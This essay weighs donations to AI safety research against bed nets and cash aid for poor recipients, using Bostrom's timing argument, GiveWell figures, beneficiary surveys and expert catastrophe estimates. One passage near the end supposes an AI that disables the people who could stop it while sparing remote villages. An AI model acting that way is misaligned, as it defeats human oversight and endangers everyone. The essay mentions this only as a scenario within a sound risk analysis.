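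The girl has more reason to wait on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond that. An early launch then threatens her chance of a normal life and offers her less in return. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best wait significantly longer, but he rejects the view. He thinks it seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, he notes, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

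### Safety work with and without delay

Some safety work, such as research on how to test or control AI systems, may lower the risk without slowing AI down. Campaigning for a pause lowers it by delaying AI. This difference hardly matters unless AI can make people live much longer as well as kill them, but then it matters a great deal, because a pause would also delay the longer lives.

The donor's $5 million of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. If AI will give the girl 1,400 years of life if there is no catastrophe, the research is worth about 12 hours of life to her instead of 26 minutes. But a longer life also makes the net more valuable, so aid is still worth about 900 times as much to her as the research.

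A delay could easily cancel out those 12 hours. During a year's delay she has about a one-in-sixty chance of dying and missing everything AI might have given her, which lowers her life expectancy by about 20 years. On these figures, research that delayed AI by just 37 minutes would give her no net benefit. A year's pause could still be worthwhile for her, but only if it lowered the risk by at least 1.4 percentage points.

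Faster progress in AI safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe and also brings forward the date when it makes sense to launch. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom puts the best wait for the average person at 9.4 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, 3.9 years if it halves each year, and 1.7 years if it falls by nine-tenths each year.

Bostrom advises developers to reach the capability quickly and then perhaps hold back from full deployment for some months or a few years, while researchers study the actual system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead describes a model in which earlier months of delay are worth more. In its main scenario, a pause does most good at the start of a period of rapid progress. After about 16 months it does more harm than good, because the existing AI is already dangerous and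 new knowledge can prevent little of the danger still to come. A pause that moves computing power into safety research is worth about twice as much at the start. Later months of delay can be worth more than earlier ones if stronger AI makes later safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects.

A pause can also backfire. Bostrom warns that work might move to less scrupulous developers, that computing power might accumulate and lead to a sudden leap when the pause ends, or that a short pause might become permanent.

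Bostrom finds that longer delays to AI become worthwhile if fewer people die in the meantime. Bed nets and vaccines prevent deaths among poor children, so a donor who wants the world to take more time over AI has an extra reason to support aid.

### Whether the gains would reach the poor

Another commenter on the forum asked why Bostrom assumes that everybody would live longer. Rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments for themselves, or the treatments might spread slowly. If the world's 3,000 or so billionaires were the only people to live for 1,400 years, the average lifespan would hardly change. Bostrom mentions that the citizens of whichever country leads in AI might gain more than others, but his paper doesn't examine the issue.

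This doubt is especially strong for aid recipients. The girl may go without a net that costs about $5, so even a cheap treatment might not reach her. If AI would do nothing for her, it only puts her at risk, and she should welcome delay even if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, each year of delay would add about five weeks to her expected life by postponing the danger.

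But Bostrom's argument can work even if she is unlikely to share in the gains. A 1-in-200 chance of living 1,400 years is enough to raise her life expectancy despite a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If AI would add only 20 years to her life, the chance would have to be one in three. Doubt about access therefore weakens the argument far more if AI's medical benefits are modest, or if the girl cares much less about her thousandth year than about her tenth.

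### Staking other people's lives

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation that risks her own life, but nobody can refuse her share of the risk from superintelligence. Jan Kulveit objected on the forum that the analysis puts a social planner in charge and ignores the patient's own preferences, such as wanting her children to be happy or wanting to live in a world she understands. Bostrom answered that working out the trade-offs can inform a patient's decision without taking it away from her. He also said he was examining one strand of ethics and would not endorse it as the whole truth.

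In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström considers this inadequate. He suspects that an average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think the question absurd. When everyone's life is at stake, he rejects the paternalism of saying that such people misunderstand what they really want and pressing on for their own good. He recognises that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

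Häggström offers a guess about people's preferences rather than evidence. Bostrom lists reasons why what people say they want may differ from what is good for them, including mistaken beliefs about the danger and concern for their grandchildren. If a majority voted to launch, the minority's lives would be risked against their will, and if the majority refused, some old and sick people who would gladly have taken the risk would die waiting for a cure. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit could still side with those who refuse, since a launch might kill them, whereas a delay only denies the others a cure.

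The girl's consent matters less for the donor's choice than for the AI developers', because funding safety research doesn't create the risk. Developers might expose her to it whether or not she agrees, and research that reduces it without delaying AI protects her from a risk she never accepted. But the same money could have bought her a bed net, and she or her parents might prefer that.

### What poor people say about risk and money

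In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight ran a survey for GiveWell. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey answers of 1,820 poor adults in four areas of Kenya and Ghana. The respondents consumed about $330 worth of goods a year on average, and fewer than half could read and write.

Interviewers described a new disease that killed 20 in every 1,000 people who caught it over ten years. They asked what respondents would pay, in instalments if necessary, for a medicine that lowered this risk by 5 in 1,000. The average answer was $393 (adjusted for local prices), or about half a year's consumption. Dividing this by the cut in risk gives nearly $79,000 per death prevented. The figure for a child under five was about $93,000.

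These values are higher than economists usually predict by scaling down figures from rich countries. Redfern and colleagues cite comparable results from Tanzania and Burkina Faso, where people valued a year of life at 3.5 to 6 times their country's income per head. A 2019 review found only 26 studies of this kind in low- and middle-income countries, and none in the poorest group.

At the rates from Kenya and Ghana, parents would value a net that lowers their small child's risk of death by one in a thousand at about $93, and research that lowers it by one in a million at about 9 cents. An adult would value a $1,000 cash grant at local prices as much as a cut of about 1.3 percentage points in her own risk of dying. That cut is thousands of times larger than the one the donor's $5 million of research would achieve.

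The 9 cents is a shaky extrapolation. It assumes that people would pay in proportion to the cut in risk, but respondents who first heard about a cut of 10 in 1,000 offered only about 50 per cent more than those who first heard about 5 in 1,000. Many could not tell 10 in 1,000 from 10 in 10,000, a problem that researchers also find among educated people. The main estimates leave out the 37 per cent of respondents who failed at least one test of understanding. Because respondents had trouble with risks of around one in a thousand, the survey can't show how people feel about risks of one in a million.

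IDinsight also asked respondents to imagine choosing between programmes for their community. About 38 per cent always chose the one that saved more children's lives, however much cash the other gave out. The share was 24 per cent in Kenya and 52 per cent in Ghana. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* puts the largest cash amount at $10 million and suggests that some respondents may have feared looking callous if they chose the money. Others doubted that people would receive the cash or use it well. In another document, GiveWell doubts that the results are "a true, credible set of preferences".

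In 2025 GiveWell paid for pilots of new survey methods, but IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that these did not make the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash grants could outweigh saving one more child's life. This suggests that the refusals in 2019 were not just a quirk of that survey, though it doesn't show whether they come from moral conviction or from dislike of the question. Either way, the refusals are no reason to favour AI safety work over bed nets, since both aim to save lives.

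The answers about age bear more directly on Bostrom's argument. When respondents chose between programmes that saved people of different ages, they valued one child under five about as much as nine adults aged 19 to 40, and they valued people over 40 even less. Some said that everyone should have a fair share of life, others that the young are weakest or have the most to contribute. Bostrom expects people's concern for their children and their concern for their parents to roughly cancel out when they think about AI. These respondents, whose average age was 40, strongly favoured children. If they thought about AI the same way, they might accept a longer wait for it than their own remaining years would justify. But their idea of a fair share presumably reflects how long people live now, and it might grow if others began living for centuries.

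### Choosing for people who have not been asked

The survey covered only adults, so people of her parents' generation answered in place of children like the girl. IDinsight picked people who resembled the recipients of GiveWell's favoured charities, but GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* notes that they were not actual recipients. The 2025 pilots added people in northern India, but GiveWell had planned for only about 100 respondents in each country.

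Polls about AI can leave out the poor entirely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This suggests considerable caution, but the statement doesn't mention any downside to waiting, and most Americans are far richer than the people who receive bed nets. Neither these pollsters nor IDinsight asked anyone to choose between aid and AI safety, or between an earlier cure for old age and a lower risk of catastrophe.

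A donor may still fund safety work for the girl's sake. Her claim to help depends on what would benefit her, and a town can build a flood wall for its children without asking them. Donors who buy bed nets also choose on behalf of the people they help, but a family can decline to use a net, and it can't opt out of the world's decisions about AI. The donor also can't say that recipients would choose safety work without evidence that they would. The limited evidence available suggests that most would choose the net if they could have only one of the two.

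IDinsight's method of asking people to decide for a whole community suits this question better than giving them cash and watching how they spend it. A family that spends its own $5 on food rather than AI research might still want donors to put billions into safety work. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that GiveWell is preparing further surveys, and one of them could describe both programmes and ask which the respondent would fund. The budgets described would have to be large enough to change the risk by several in a thousand, since respondents have trouble with anything much smaller.

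## How much money changes each risk, and whether an AI catastrophe would reach the poor

A bednet lowers a small child's risk of death by several in a thousand where malaria is common, more than the one in a thousand assumed so far for the donor's nets. Researchers have tested nets in trials, but nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work changes the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### What a net does for one child

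GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through the figures for Uganda. Delivering a net costs a little over $4. But some nets go unused, and most of the people who sleep under the rest are over five, so it costs about $22 to get one more child under five to sleep under a net. Without nets, malaria would kill 0.64 per cent of these children each year. A net cuts that risk by 51 per cent and protects for about two years, so it lowers one child's risk of death by

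0.0064 × 0.51 × 2 = 0.0065, or 6.5 in 1,000.

This comes to about $3,400 per death prevented. GiveWell raises the figure to about $5,000, mainly because other funders might have paid for some of the nets anyway.

The donor's illustrative figures, a cut of one in a thousand at $5 a head, also imply $5,000 per death. They average over everybody under the nets, including adults, who seldom die of malaria. A small child gains much more than this average. On the Ugandan figures, a net is worth about 130 days of life to her rather than 20, and the break-even reduction rises from 0.0011 to about 0.0072. (The girl in the malarial district is three, and malaria mostly kills younger children, so she gains somewhat less than this.)

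The trial evidence behind these estimates is good. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021) cites a review of five trials in which nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17 per cent. *Essential interventions for child health* summarises an earlier version of that review, which found that nets saved 5.5 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected (margin of error 3.4 to 7.7). GiveWell's Ugandan figures imply only about 3.3, partly because they allow for insecticide-resistant mosquitoes.

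GiveWell recently checked whether nets work as well outside trials as in them. In May 2026 it approved its largest grant so far (GiveWell, *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029*, 2026). The grant provides $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where malaria would kill an estimated 0.88 per cent of small children a year. GiveWell expects the money to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each.

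GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains how researchers checked the effect of net campaigns. Congolese provinces hand out nets at different times, so the researchers could compare households on either side of a provincial border when only one side had recently received nets. The campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths. GiveWell has paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

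The malaria death rate is the least reliable number, because few Congolese deaths have a reliably recorded cause. GiveWell thinks its estimate of malaria's share of child deaths could be off by 30 per cent in either direction. Congolese nets also wear out after about 18 months. Across the places it funds, GiveWell estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying of malaria by between 24 and 56 per cent. In the Congo, that would lower each protected child's risk by roughly 3 to 7 in 1,000.

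### What the next dollar buys

These are averages, and a new donation may do less. GiveWell rates the good a programme does per dollar as a multiple of a fixed benchmark, and it funds programmes above a certain bar. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell lowered the bar from 8 times the benchmark to 6 earlier in the year because it expected to have more money. GiveWell estimates that this may lead to about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made.

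The Congo grant scored about 16 times the benchmark. A programme at the new bar with the same mix of benefits would prevent a death for about $11,000, compared with about $8,200 at the old bar. The next donation to nets could still be more cost-effective than the new bar requires. A forum post, *givewell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, argues that a large grant sets a price for a charity's work rather than making the charity "full". Even if AMF's next project scored only 12, that would be twice the new bar, and the project would prevent a death for about $5,500.

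For a donor who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible, the most that safety work can cost depends on the cost of nets. If nets cost $5,000 per death prevented, safety work prevents more deaths per dollar as long as it costs less than $400 billion per percentage point of risk reduced. If nets cost $11,000 per death prevented, that limit rises to $880 billion.

The lower bar affects a single recipient's claim differently, because extra money may go to places with less malaria. In Zambia, GiveWell puts the yearly death rate among small children at 0.25 per cent. A net as effective and durable there as in Uganda would lower a child's risk by about 2.6 in 1,000. The break-even reduction would then be 0.0028 instead of 0.0072.

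### How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates of the danger from AI vary much more than estimates of malaria deaths, and often refer to different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 responses had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

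This question is hard to apply to the girl because it has no deadline, so it covers catastrophes that might happen after she has died of old age. It also includes disempowerment, in which people lose control of their future but may live on. The answers also depend on the wording, and AI Impacts, which runs the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it keeps several wordings for that reason.

Forecasters tend to give lower numbers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held between June and October 2022, in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 1 per cent. Asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, superforecasters said 0.73 per cent and experts said 5 per cent.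 *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with about 3 points of that coming from AI.

Some people who work or have worked at AI companies are far more worried. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

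Official assessments provide fewer figures to calculate with. The International AI Safety Report discusses a catastrophic loss of control over AI but gives no probability for it.

The table compares some of these estimates with the effect of a bed net on a small child in Uganda. It treats each estimate as the chance that an event kills everyone within ten years, which favors safety work when the original estimate is for a less deadly event or a later date.

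| Estimate | Chance | Cut needed to match a net | Share of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.78 percentage points | More than all of it |
| Metaculus users, by 2100 | 3% | 0.76 points | 25% |
| AI researchers, median, no date | 5% | 0.75 points | 15% |
| Hubinger, within a decade | 10% | 0.72 points | 7% |
| AI researchers, mean, no date | 16% | 0.68 points | 4% |
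| Irving, no date | 50% | 0.46 points | 1% |

The risk estimates differ almost seventyfold, but the absolute reduction in risk that safety work would need to achieve to help the child as much as a bed net changes by less than half. A high estimate strengthens the case for safety work mainly because there is more risk to remove. On Irving's estimate, safety work would need to remove only a hundredth of the risk, while on the superforecasters' estimate, even removing all of it would help the child less than a net would.

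It is unclear whose estimate to trust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, which may make them too relaxed. But people who seek out the subject may be unusually alarmed. Before the Harvard event, its audience averaged 50.5 per cent on a similar question, roughly three times the researchers' average.

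### What a given sum might achieve

Published estimates of how much spending reduces risk are scarcer, and they rely heavily on assumption. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a well-known estimate for biological threats by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity worldwide would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent.

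Thorstad points out that a 1 per cent cut in risk can be relative or absolute. A relative cut would lower a 10 per cent risk to 9.9 per cent, while an absolute cut would lower it to 9 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie meant a relative cut. The most alarming of their three models gives an estimate of 0.005 to 0.02 extinction-level catastrophes per century, so $250 billion would lower the risk by at most 0.02 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that is at least $156,000 for each death prevented. They considered the programme cheap because they also counted people who would live over the next million years.

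Shulman and Thornley were more hopeful, estimating that their $400 billion package would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points and probably by 0.5. The table shows what each assumption would mean for a small child in Uganda if the cost rose in proportion to the cut in risk and the catastrophe killed everyone.

| Assumption | Cost per percentage point | Cost of matching a net |
|---|---|---|
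| The donor's illustrative figure | $50 billion | $36 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, probable cut | $800 billion | $570 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum cut | $4 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest risk | $12.5 trillion | $9 trillion |

None of these figures measures AI safety research, and a good AI project might achieve much more per dollar. But the examples so far have assumed that $5 million cuts the risk by one in a million, which is clearly optimistic compared with the published figures. If safety work is only a sixteenth as effective, as Shulman and Thornley's probable figure implies, it no longer prevents more deaths per dollar than nets at $5,000 a life.

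Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, provide indirect evidence that precautions might substantially reduce the danger. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five stayed above 10 per cent. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the chance was 21.5 per cent without precautions and still above 10 per cent with them. The survey did not cover what the precautions would cost.

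### Why the figure is so uncertain

Researchers can measure the effect of bed nets by comparing deaths in villages with and without them, but they can't compare worlds with and without an AI safety grant. Even if no catastrophe ever happens, nobody will know whether the grant helped. The donor has to guess how likely it is that the funded researchers will discover something useful, that the right AI company will adopt it, and that it will work on the system that would otherwise have caused the disaster.

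Small changes in such guesses have large effects. Suppose each of those three steps has a one-in-ten chance of success, and that success at all three would remove a thousandth of a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. The grant then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million. If each step has a one-in-five chance instead, which doesn't seem obviously wrong either, the reduction is eight times as large.

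A donation's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. GiveWell takes about a third off its estimate for Uganda because a donation for nets may lead other funders to spend elsewhere. AI companies do safety research of their own, so an estimate for donations to safety work would need a similar correction for research the companies would have paid for anyway.

Some safety work may raise the risk, as a contributor to Sanjay's thread feared. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by five in a million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by one in a million, which is the donor's figure. If the two chances were equal, the average benefit would be zero. If harm were more likely than help, more spending would make the girl's prospects worse and could never achieve the break-even reduction.

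The donor needn't treat the benefit as zero, because a guess can be wrong in either direction and some safety projects may be far better than average. But he can give the girl's parents a rough estimate of how much a net would help her, and he has no such estimate for a grant to AI researchers.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Everything so far assumes that the catastrophe would certainly kill the girl. Extinction would, but many of the events experts fear would not kill everyone. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 12 per cent, but the chance of it causing extinction by then at only about 3 per cent.

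Let e be her exposure, the chance that she would die if the catastrophe happened. Safety work then gives her only δe(L − T) years. The net is worth slightly more than before, because she might survive the catastrophe and enjoy the rest of her life. The break-even reduction becomes

δ = r[L/(e(L − T)) − p].

When e is 1, this is the same as the earlier formula. The next table again uses the Ugandan figures, with a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in ten years.

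| Her chance of dying if it happens | Value of the donor's safety work to her | Cut needed to match a net |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 minutes | 0.72 percentage points |
| 50% | 13 minutes | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 5 minutes | 3.9 points |
| 10% | 2.6 minutes | 7.8 points |
| 5% | 1.3 minutes | 16 points, more than the whole danger |

The case for safety work on a poor person's behalf is proportional to her exposure to an AI catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity and she is no safer than anyone else, safety work would have to remove more than three-quarters of the danger to help her as much as a bed net would.

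The definition of catastrophe therefore matters as much as its probability. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so an event that met the financial threshold might kill nobody. If an event killed a million people at random, she would have a one-in-8,000 chance of being among them. Even at the experts' probability of 21.5 per cent, her risk from such an event would be about one in 37,000, and a net removes about 240 times as much risk.

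Partial catastrophes still add to her risk. If the tournament's experts were right, her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe this century is at least about 4 per cent, made up of 3 per cent from extinction and a tenth of the 9 per cent chance of a partial catastrophe. If the partial catastrophes killed most of humanity, her chance of dying could be nearly 12 per cent.

### Whether the poor would be safer

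Whether the girl is more or less exposed than other people depends on how the catastrophe kills. In an engineered pandemic, poverty would probably increase her risk. Murray and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2006 that death rates in the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 varied more than thirtyfold between countries, and that income differences explained much of the variation. They calculated that a similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96 per cent of them in developing countries.

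Remoteness can help only if people can keep the disease out. In 1918 a ship brought influenza to Western Samoa, and about a fifth of the population died. Nearby American Samoa turned ships away and had no deaths. Keeping a disease out would be hard in a landlocked district with busy markets and open borders. Age also matters. Covid-19 mostly spared children, whereas the 1918 influenza killed many young adults, and a designed pathogen might follow neither pattern.

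If AI brought down computer networks or financial markets, poor farming families might at first suffer less than city dwellers who buy all their food. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors, and a family that grows its own maize depends little on any of them from day to day. But the family may depend on trade for fertiliser, fuel and medicine. A collapse of the global food supply could also kill people far from where it began. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke would block the sunlight that crops need.

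Poor families rely on distant institutions even for bednets. GiveWell estimates that without mass campaigns, only about a quarter of small children in the Congo would sleep under a net. In the months after a campaign, more than 80 per cent of babies there sleep under one, but this falls to about half after two years and a fifth after three. If trade and aid stopped, most children would lose this protection within three years. Losing nets alone would add less than half a percentage point a year to a small child's risk of death, but losing vaccines, medicines and food supplies at the same time would add more.

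Shocks much smaller than an AI catastrophe already reach poor families. When rich countries cut foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell approved 25 grants worth $53 million to meet urgent needs the cuts created, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). After a global collapse, there might be nobody with the money to meet such needs.

An AI trying to kill every human would have no reason to spare remote villages, but one trying only to disable the people who could stop it might ignore those villages, at least for a time. In that case the girl might outlive most people in rich countries, and safety work would protect the donor more than it protected her.

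If the poor are more exposed than average, the girl has a stronger claim on AI safety work than a rich child does, although a bed net would still do far more for her at ordinary budgets. If they are less exposed, there is less overlap between the people aid helps and the potential victims of an AI catastrophe. At the extreme, if the catastrophe never reached her district, she would be like the ten patients in Curran's example, who gain nothing from the research that protects everyone else.

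## When aid pays off and when AI risk falls

How much of aid's benefit a recipient would lose in an AI catastrophe depends on when she receives that benefit. If a woman spends a cash grant within five years and AI kills her in ten, she has already received its full benefit. A bed net protects a girl for only about two years, but if it saves her life, she could benefit for decades, and dying in the same catastrophe would cut that benefit short.

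The economic benefits of deworming take years to begin. Charities give children pills that kill parasitic worms, partly in the hope that healthier children will earn more as adults. GiveWell assumes that the extra earnings begin eight years after treatment and last for forty, so a child treated in 2026 would benefit from 2034 to 2074 (Cohen 2023, *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*). The main evidence is a trial in Kenya whose researchers surveyed people about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. They found incomes about 10 per cent higher, but GiveWell's best guess is that the true effect is only about 1.4 per cent.

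### A danger that comes every year

Most of the earlier calculations put the whole danger from AI in a single year, although it may last much longer. Let h be the yearly hazard, roughly the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. The chance of reaching year t without one is then e^(−ht). If aid gives someone a steady benefit from year a to year b, the share she can expect to enjoy is the average of e^(−ht) over those years:

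[e^(−ha) − e^(−hb)] / [h(b − a)].

With a hazard of 3 per cent a year, cash spent evenly over five years keeps (1 − e^(−0.15)) / 0.15, or 93 per cent, of its value. Sixty years of life keep (1 − e^(−1.8)) / 1.8, or 46 per cent, of their value, equivalent to about 28 years. Extra earnings in years 8 to 48 keep (e^(−0.24) − e^(−1.44)) / 1.2, also 46 per cent. The table gives the shares for other hazards, and for a 10 per cent risk in year 10 only.

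| Benefit | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year | 10% a year | Single 10% danger in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash spent over 5 years | nearly 100% | 98% | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Sixty years of life | 97% | 75% | 46% | 17% | 92% |
| Earnings in years 8 to 48 | 97% | 76% | 46% | 11% | 90% |

A hazard of AI catastrophe of 1 per cent a year is close to Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade. A hazard of 3 per cent a year implies a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years and an 83 per cent chance within sixty, which is higher than most published estimates.

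Aid does much better in the last column because the danger passes. The chance of a catastrophe in the first ten years is about the same with a hazard of 1 per cent a year as with a single 10 per cent danger. But the continuing hazard shortens the girl's sixty years by a quarter on average, and the passing one by only a twelfth. A donor therefore needs to judge whether people who survive the first years of very powerful AI will then be safe from it. The date of a passing danger also matters. If the 10 per cent danger came in year 30 instead of year 10, the average reduction would be only 5 per cent, and safety work that prevented the catastrophe would give her 30 more years instead of 50.

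These differences can change which kind of aid is best. Suppose that, leaving AI aside, a sum spent on cash grants does 100 units of good and the same sum spent on a programme with lifelong benefits does 150. With a hazard of 3 per cent a year, the cash is worth 93 and the programme only 70, so the donor should switch to cash. With the single 10 per cent danger, the cash is worth 100 and the programme 138, so the programme is still better.

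A hazard of 3 per cent a year roughly halves the value of the donor's net to the girl, from about 20 days of life to 10. That is still far more than she gets from the $5 million of safety work, which gives her less than half an hour.

*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, by Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team, also defends work outside AI. It argues that if AI solved a problem in five years, five years of help would still have been worth giving, and that most of the value of such work survives unless a catastrophe is very likely. A commenter asked about a more moderate claim, that AI removes 50 to 90 per cent of the value of other causes. Over the girl's sixty years, a hazard of 3 per cent a year would remove about half the value, but removing 90 per cent would require about 17 per cent a year.

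### Whether to count a saved life by its years

The table values a saved life by the years it adds. One could instead give every averted death the same value, however long the child then lives. A catastrophe would then reduce the net's value only if it came during the roughly two years in which the net prevents deaths. With a hazard of 3 per cent, the net would keep 97 per cent of its value, but deworming would still keep only 46 per cent.

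The choice can decide whether nets beat cash. The benchmark behind GiveWell's bar of six measures what very poor people gain from being able to spend more. On that scale, GiveWell (2026) rates the grants of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor families cash, at three to four. Imagine a life-saving programme that scores exactly six before anyone allows for AI. With a hazard of 3 per cent and a fixed value per life, it still scores about six. If one counts years of life instead, it scores about three, no better than GiveDirectly's cash. (This assumes that nearly all the benefits of the cash come early.)

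Joshi (2022) examined GiveWell's model in *SoGive review of GiveWell’s discount rates*, written for SoGive, an organisation that analyses charities. At the time, the model did not count the years this way. A higher risk of extinction lowered the value of extra income in later life, but not the value of saving a life. Joshi considered this inconsistent, since extinction would cut short a saved life too.

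A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post took the opposite view of nets, arguing that because a net lasts only about three years, progress in AI should not affect a donor's willingness to buy one unless AI will change things within about four years. The commenter is right about when a net saves lives but doesn't account for how long the people it saves go on to live.

Both methods have awkward results. With a fixed value, saving a child the day before a catastrophe that is certain to kill her counts for as much as giving her sixty more years. If the value depends on expected years of life, a rescuer would need to know how long a drowning child is likely to live, which few people would ask before pulling her out. A defender of the overlap argument can't use a fixed value, because the argument's second premise is that the benefits of aid last only as long as the recipient lives. A donor who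 accepts that premise should also accept that a lasting danger from AI lowers the value of nets relative to cash.

### The debate over GiveWell's discount rate

A discount rate is the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of a benefit for each year before it arrives. GiveWell's rate for future income is 4 per cent. It includes 1.7 points because people will probably be richer later and so gain less from extra money, and 0.9 points because benefits such as better nutrition tend to build on themselves if they come early. The other 1.4 points are for "temporal uncertainty", the chance that an upheaval such as a catastrophe, political instability or major economic change stops the benefit from arriving. GiveWell doesn't discount a benefit merely for coming later.

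There is very little evidence behind the 1.4 points. Joshi found that GiveWell put the chance of such an upheaval at about 0.5 per cent a year in a 2018 document, based on an intuitive feeling, and raised it to 1.4 per cent in a 2020 document, based on a researcher's judgement. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used 0.1 per cent for the chance of extinction. One of Joshi's colleagues made a quick estimate of 2.3 per cent, made up of 1 point for pandemics, 0.5 for nuclear weapons, 0.5 for other conflicts, 0.2 for other causes and only 0.1 for AI. The AI figure came from Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI within a century.

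Joshi tentatively recommended raising GiveWell's discount rate to 4.8 per cent, a figure that includes a small reduction for uncertainty about the right rate. At 4 per cent, a benefit of $1,000 in forty years is worth $208 today. If the right rate is equally likely to be 3 or 5 per cent, the benefit is worth $224 on average, because it is worth $307 at the lower rate and $142 at the higher one. A donor who is unsure how dangerous AI is should reason in the same way. If the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 6 per cent a year, the girl can expect to keep 64 per cent of her sixty years, compared with 46 per cent if the hazard is known to be 3 per cent.

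A 2022 forum post, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argued for much higher discount rates because of transformative AI (TAI), which is AI that could radically change the world. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 50 per cent chance of TAI by 2040. Spread evenly over eighteen years, that is a 3.8 per cent chance each year. The median date in a survey of 738 experts was 2059, which gives 1.9 per cent a year. From these figures, the post arrived at rounded overall discount rates of 7 and 5 per cent. The table shows how each proposal would change GiveWell's estimate of the value of deworming.

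| Source of the rate | Rate | Effect on the value of deworming |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities' review | 4.3% | about −6% |
| Joshi | 4.8% | about −15% |
| TAI by 2059 | 5% | −19% |
| TAI by 2040 | 7% | −45 to −46% |
| J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers | 10% | −64 to −68% |

(The effect of the 4.3 per cent rate is an estimate that assumes steady earnings in years 8 to 48. The same assumption closely reproduces the published effects of the 5 and 10 per cent rates.)

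Other kinds of aid are less sensitive to the discount rate. Joshi calculated that a rate of 10 per cent would lower the value of the Against Malaria Foundation's work by 14 per cent and of GiveDirectly's by 11 per cent. The value of the foundation's nets would fall because GiveWell credits them partly with raising children's later earnings, which it discounts. If GiveWell also discounted the years of life saved, the value would fall far more.

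However, the rates based on TAI discount for the arrival of powerful AI, which need not be catastrophic. A commenter on the post pointed out that even if powerful AI arrived soon, it might take years to affect the poorest countries. In that case a dewormed child would go on earning a little more, as GiveWell assumes. The commenter suggested discounting life-saving programmes, at least, only for extinction or global catastrophe.

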